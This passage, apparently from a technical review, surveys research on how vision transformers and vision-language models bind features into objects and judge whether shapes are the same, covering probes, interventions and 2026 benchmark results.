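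The main network had 12 layers of 12 attention heads, each performing self-attention with its own weights. For every head, Lepori and colleagues measured how much of the attention from an object's patches went to patches outside the object. In a network pretrained with CLIP, most heads in the first six layers kept attention within one object. Attention within objects peaked in layer 3, counting from 0, and attention between objects peaked in layer 6. In the harder task, attention between the two pairs came last. This is the expected order if the network first represents each object and then compares the representations.

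Attention within an object doesn't necessarily mean that the network has grouped the object's parts. Each object lay inside its own block of four adjacent patches, so a head that attended mostly to nearby patches would produce a similar pattern.

Interventions on the network's internal responses give stronger evidence. Lepori and colleagues looked for a part of the embeddings that carried colour but not shape, and another that carried shape but not colour. In an image whose two objects differed only in colour, they replaced the colour part of one object's embeddings with one from another image, so that the two colours matched. If the answer changed to "same", the network had been using that part to compare colours. This worked well in the early layers of CLIP and DINOv2 but failed from layer 5 onwards, by which point the network had probably passed the information on.

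They also gave both objects artificial colours or shapes to test whether the comparison depends on familiar ones. The comparison worked best when the artificial description was the sum of two familiar descriptions, less well when it lay between two familiar descriptions, and not at all when it consisted of random numbers. The network had therefore learned more than a list of objects, but its comparison still depended on which colours or shapes it was comparing.

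In the harder task, a probe found one direction in the embeddings that stood for "same" and another that stood for "different". Adding the "different" direction to a pair of identical objects,

$$x_i \rightarrow x_i + d_{\text{different}}$$

reliably made the CLIP network treat that pair as different when the change was made in layer 5. Adding the "same" direction to a pair that was already the same had little effect. Since one direction worked for many pairs of objects, the network seems to represent the relation separately from the objects. No comparable result for a convolutional network seems to have appeared.

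Lepori and colleagues trained transformers from random weights to find out what happens when a stage is missing. These transformers did not develop the two stages clearly. The training images covered only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour. Some networks also received an extra training signal that rewarded storing shape and colour in separate parts of the embedding. Another signal rewarded attention first within objects and then between them. The table gives accuracy on new images, in per cent.

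| Task | Extra training signal | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | None | 76.5 | 76.0 |
| Two objects | Separate shape and colour | 94.6 | 86.1 |
| Two objects | Staged attention | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| Two pairs | None | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| Two pairs | Separate shape and colour | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Two pairs | Staged attention | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Two pairs | Both | 94.1 | 77.4 |

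Either signal was enough for the simpler task, but the harder task needed both. Lepori and colleagues conclude that a network can fail because it represents the objects badly or compares them badly. The staged-attention signal requires knowing which patches belong to which object, so it supplies that grouping during training, much as the Siamese network's split images supply it in the input. The signal also affects both stages at once, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of grouping from that of comparison.

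### Do two patches belong to the same object?

Li and colleagues tested for binding in ordinary photographs. They trained a probe to judge from the embeddings $x$ and $y$ of two patches whether the patches belong to the same object:

$$P(\text{same object})=\sigma\big(x^{\top}Wy+b\big)$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ but not the transformer. Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6 per cent of the time. A single cut-off on the distance between embeddings raises accuracy to 77.2 per cent. The probe reached 90.2 per cent on the large version of DINOv2 and did better than a probe that only compared the patches' object categories.

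The signal was less reliable for identical objects. In a test image with two identical red cars, the middle layers of DINOv2 represented the cars as separate objects, but later layers increasingly represented them as one. Each patch's position also became harder to recover in the later layers. For the same-different task, it would therefore be best to compare objects before these later layers.

Li and colleagues then took the part of each patch's embedding that the probe relied on and shuffled it among the patches of the image. A standard score for segmenting individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent, and the loss that DINOv2 minimises in training rose from 0.618 to 0.675. The network therefore seems to use this information. How it does so is less clear, because the probe's scores correlated only weakly with attention in the next layer. Li and colleagues highlight correlations of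 0.16 and 0.20, the higher of which accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation.

*I Walk the Line*, by Tartaglini and Lepori, tests which visual cues contribute to binding. Each test image contains two identical filled blobs, 5 to 12 pixels apart, so colour and shape can't separate them and nearness helps less than usual. Probes still identified whether two patches came from the same blob, with a best accuracy of 90.4 to 99.0 per cent depending on the transformer. When the researchers broke up the outlines by rotating or rearranging the patches, the best accuracy fell to between 81.3 and 87.3 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Continuous contours therefore help, but the networks also use other cues. Part of the drop may have occurred because the researchers trained the probes only on intact blobs.

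Tartaglini and Lepori also disabled the five heads most sensitive to continuous contours by replacing their outputs with averages. In at least one layer of each network, this usually reduced the probe's performance more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones, and the difference was larger than when they disabled random heads. They consider this result somewhat preliminary.

The next table compares these results with the same-different scores from Lepori and colleagues, all in per cent. The networks in the first column of results are larger than the others, so small differences between columns mean little. MAE learns by filling in hidden patches of an image. The realistic scenes are three-dimensional, like those in Tartaglini and colleagues' test, but the networks had trained only on flat coloured shapes.

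| Pretraining | Same-object probe, photographs | Same-object probe, identical blobs | Same-different, two objects | Same-different, two pairs | Same-different, realistic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2 | 98.7 | 99.5 | 98.2 | 48.0 |
| ImageNet labels | 84.2 | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.3 | 53.0 |
| CLIP | 82.9 | 91.3 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 93.9 |
| MAE | 76.3 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 93.4 | 52.4 |

A strong binding signal doesn't reliably predict that a network will judge sameness well. The CLIP network had the weakest signal for identical blobs, yet it was the only one to do better than chance on the realistic scenes. DINOv2 showed the two stages of attention on those scenes too, but still failed. MAE had almost no signal in photographs but the strongest for blobs, so a weak result with one kind of image doesn't show that a network can't bind. MAE also did better on two pairs than the ImageNet network,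 although its attention heads didn't divide clearly into stages, so the stages may help with comparison without being necessary for it.

The probe may also overstate how well the models bind patches into objects. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, tested it on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The average probability that the probe assigned to two patches of the same large object fell from 0.74 when they were less than three patches apart to 0.50 when they were 22 to 32 apart. The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. Singal concludes that the signal mostly reflects local coherence, plus a weaker tendency to group things of the same class. That tendency would be unhelpful in problem 1, where both curves are always of the same class.

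### The missing comparison with convolutional networks

None of these four studies tested a convolutional network. Their results weaken the general argument for built-in object biases, but the binding explanation would also predict that transformers succeed, because they already have flexible routing.

A transformer trained from random weights on all 256 objects scored only 80.5 per cent on the two-object task, so flexible routing isn't enough by itself. Pretraining the same architecture raised the score to at least 95 per cent. Tartaglini and colleagues found that pretraining also greatly improves convolutional networks, so a fair comparison would need to give both architectures the same pretraining.

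Researchers could apply the same-object probe to a ResNet that has learned problem 1, treating each position in a feature map as a patch. They would need a fairly early map, because positions in later ones have receptive fields that cover both curves. If the probe succeeded, they could shuffle the information it used and test whether the ResNet became less accurate at judging sameness. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that it relied on binding. If the probe failed, the information might still exist in a form this probe can't detect.

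### Models that answer questions about images

A vision-language model connects a vision network, usually a transformer, to a language model so it can answer questions about images. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) proposed that many of these models' errors are binding errors. They tested GPT-4o and three other leading models. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the pattern of errors now matters more than the scores.

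In one test, the models had to find a green circle among red ones and were always right, even with 50 distractors. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90 per cent with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. Both tasks involve many objects, but only the second requires a model to determine which colour goes with which shape.

The models also made more mistakes in describing a scene when its objects shared features in a way that made them easy to mix up. For example, a model's description of a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle might include a yellow X. This is the superposition problem from the fruit example. Campbell and colleagues argue from such mistakes that the models represent colour and shape separately. Separate features help a network deal with new combinations, but they also make binding necessary.

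Later work suggests that these models have binding mechanisms that sometimes fail. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that the models track objects using location-based indices that don't depend on the objects' appearance, and traced binding errors to failures of this system. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) attributes errors in one model, Qwen2.5-VL, to interference between objects whose representations partly overlap.

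A question can also change how a model represents an image. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, placed questions such as "How many shapes are red?" before the image and found that the model marked the relevant objects internally. When they added this mark to an object of another colour, the model often counted that object too. Adding or removing marks changed the answer as intended about 60 per cent of the time in counting and almost always in some other tasks. This resembles the selective attention that Serre describes in people, but the signal comes from words earlier in the input, not from feedback to earlier layers.

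### Shapes without names

A vision-language model can also fail to match two shapes even when its internal responses contain enough information to match them. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, showed models a reference shape in one image and asked which of four shapes in a second image matched it. Some shapes were familiar, such as stars and circles, and others were random squiggles similar to the curves in the SVRT. Random guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time.

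Qwen3-VL-8B matched familiar shapes correctly 99.7 per cent of the time and squiggles 57.1 per cent of the time. When the researchers instead chose the best match by comparing the model's internal responses to the shapes, the match was correct for 86.1 per cent of squiggles. Asking the model to reason in words lowered its accuracy on squiggles to 37.7 per cent. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that vision-language models tend to name what they see and compare the names, which works badly for shapes without names.

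Two kinds of further training support this conclusion. Teaching the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B to call each squiggle by an ordinary word such as "cup" raised its accuracy from 29.0 to 86.0 per cent. Training it on the matching task itself, with 1,000 pairs of images, produced scores of 98.7 per cent on new squiggles of the same complexity and 99.4 per cent on small mazes, a shape absent from this training, but only 62.8 per cent on the most complex mazes. The original failure was therefore due largely to training and not to the architecture. It also wasn't mainly a failure to separate objects, since the researchers had marked the regions used to compare internal responses, and those responses contained most of the information needed for matching.

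In *Same or Not?*, Marsili, Mehta and colleagues (2025) found that training on comparisons also helps with photographs. They collected 561,000 questions about whether two photographs show the same physical object. Training on these raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy from 70.4 to 88.9 per cent on new household objects, and from 84.0 to 92.5 per cent on judging whether two bird photographs show the same species. Each object had its own image, as with a Siamese network, so these gains come from better descriptions or comparisons, not from separating objects within a scene.

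### The leading models of 2026

There seem to be no SVRT or PSVRT results for the newest models of late 2026, and related tests from earlier in the year give very different impressions. In *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to choose between a scene with the same shapes as two examples and a scene with the same relation of colour or size. Both models chose the matching relation every time, even after the researchers removed a cue that could have given the answer away. But colours and sizes are easy to put into words, so this doesn't test whether the models can compare shapes that have no names.

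Such shapes were still very difficult in July 2026, when Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models on 17 visual tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers*. In one task, which is close to problem 1, models had to count the silhouettes that were exact copies of a template, moved but not turned. In another, they had to count the shapes that appeared only once among others that had duplicates. No model answered more than one of the five questions in this second task correctly. Over all 17 tasks, the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6 per cent, and people averaged 96.1 per cent. Coding agents that could write and run their own image-analysis programs scored between 24.7 and 50.6 per cent.

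*SYNCR* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI's next generation of models, on comparing videos. The model scored 64.5 per cent and people scored 89.5 per cent. Because the task was comparing videos, the scores are only weak evidence of whether the newer models can match shapes.

The models could also have scored low on shapes while judging individual pairs fairly well. In Zhang and colleagues' test, an answer is correct only if the total is exactly right, and ten shapes make 45 pairs. A model that judged each pair correctly 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 45 right in only about 10 per cent of images.
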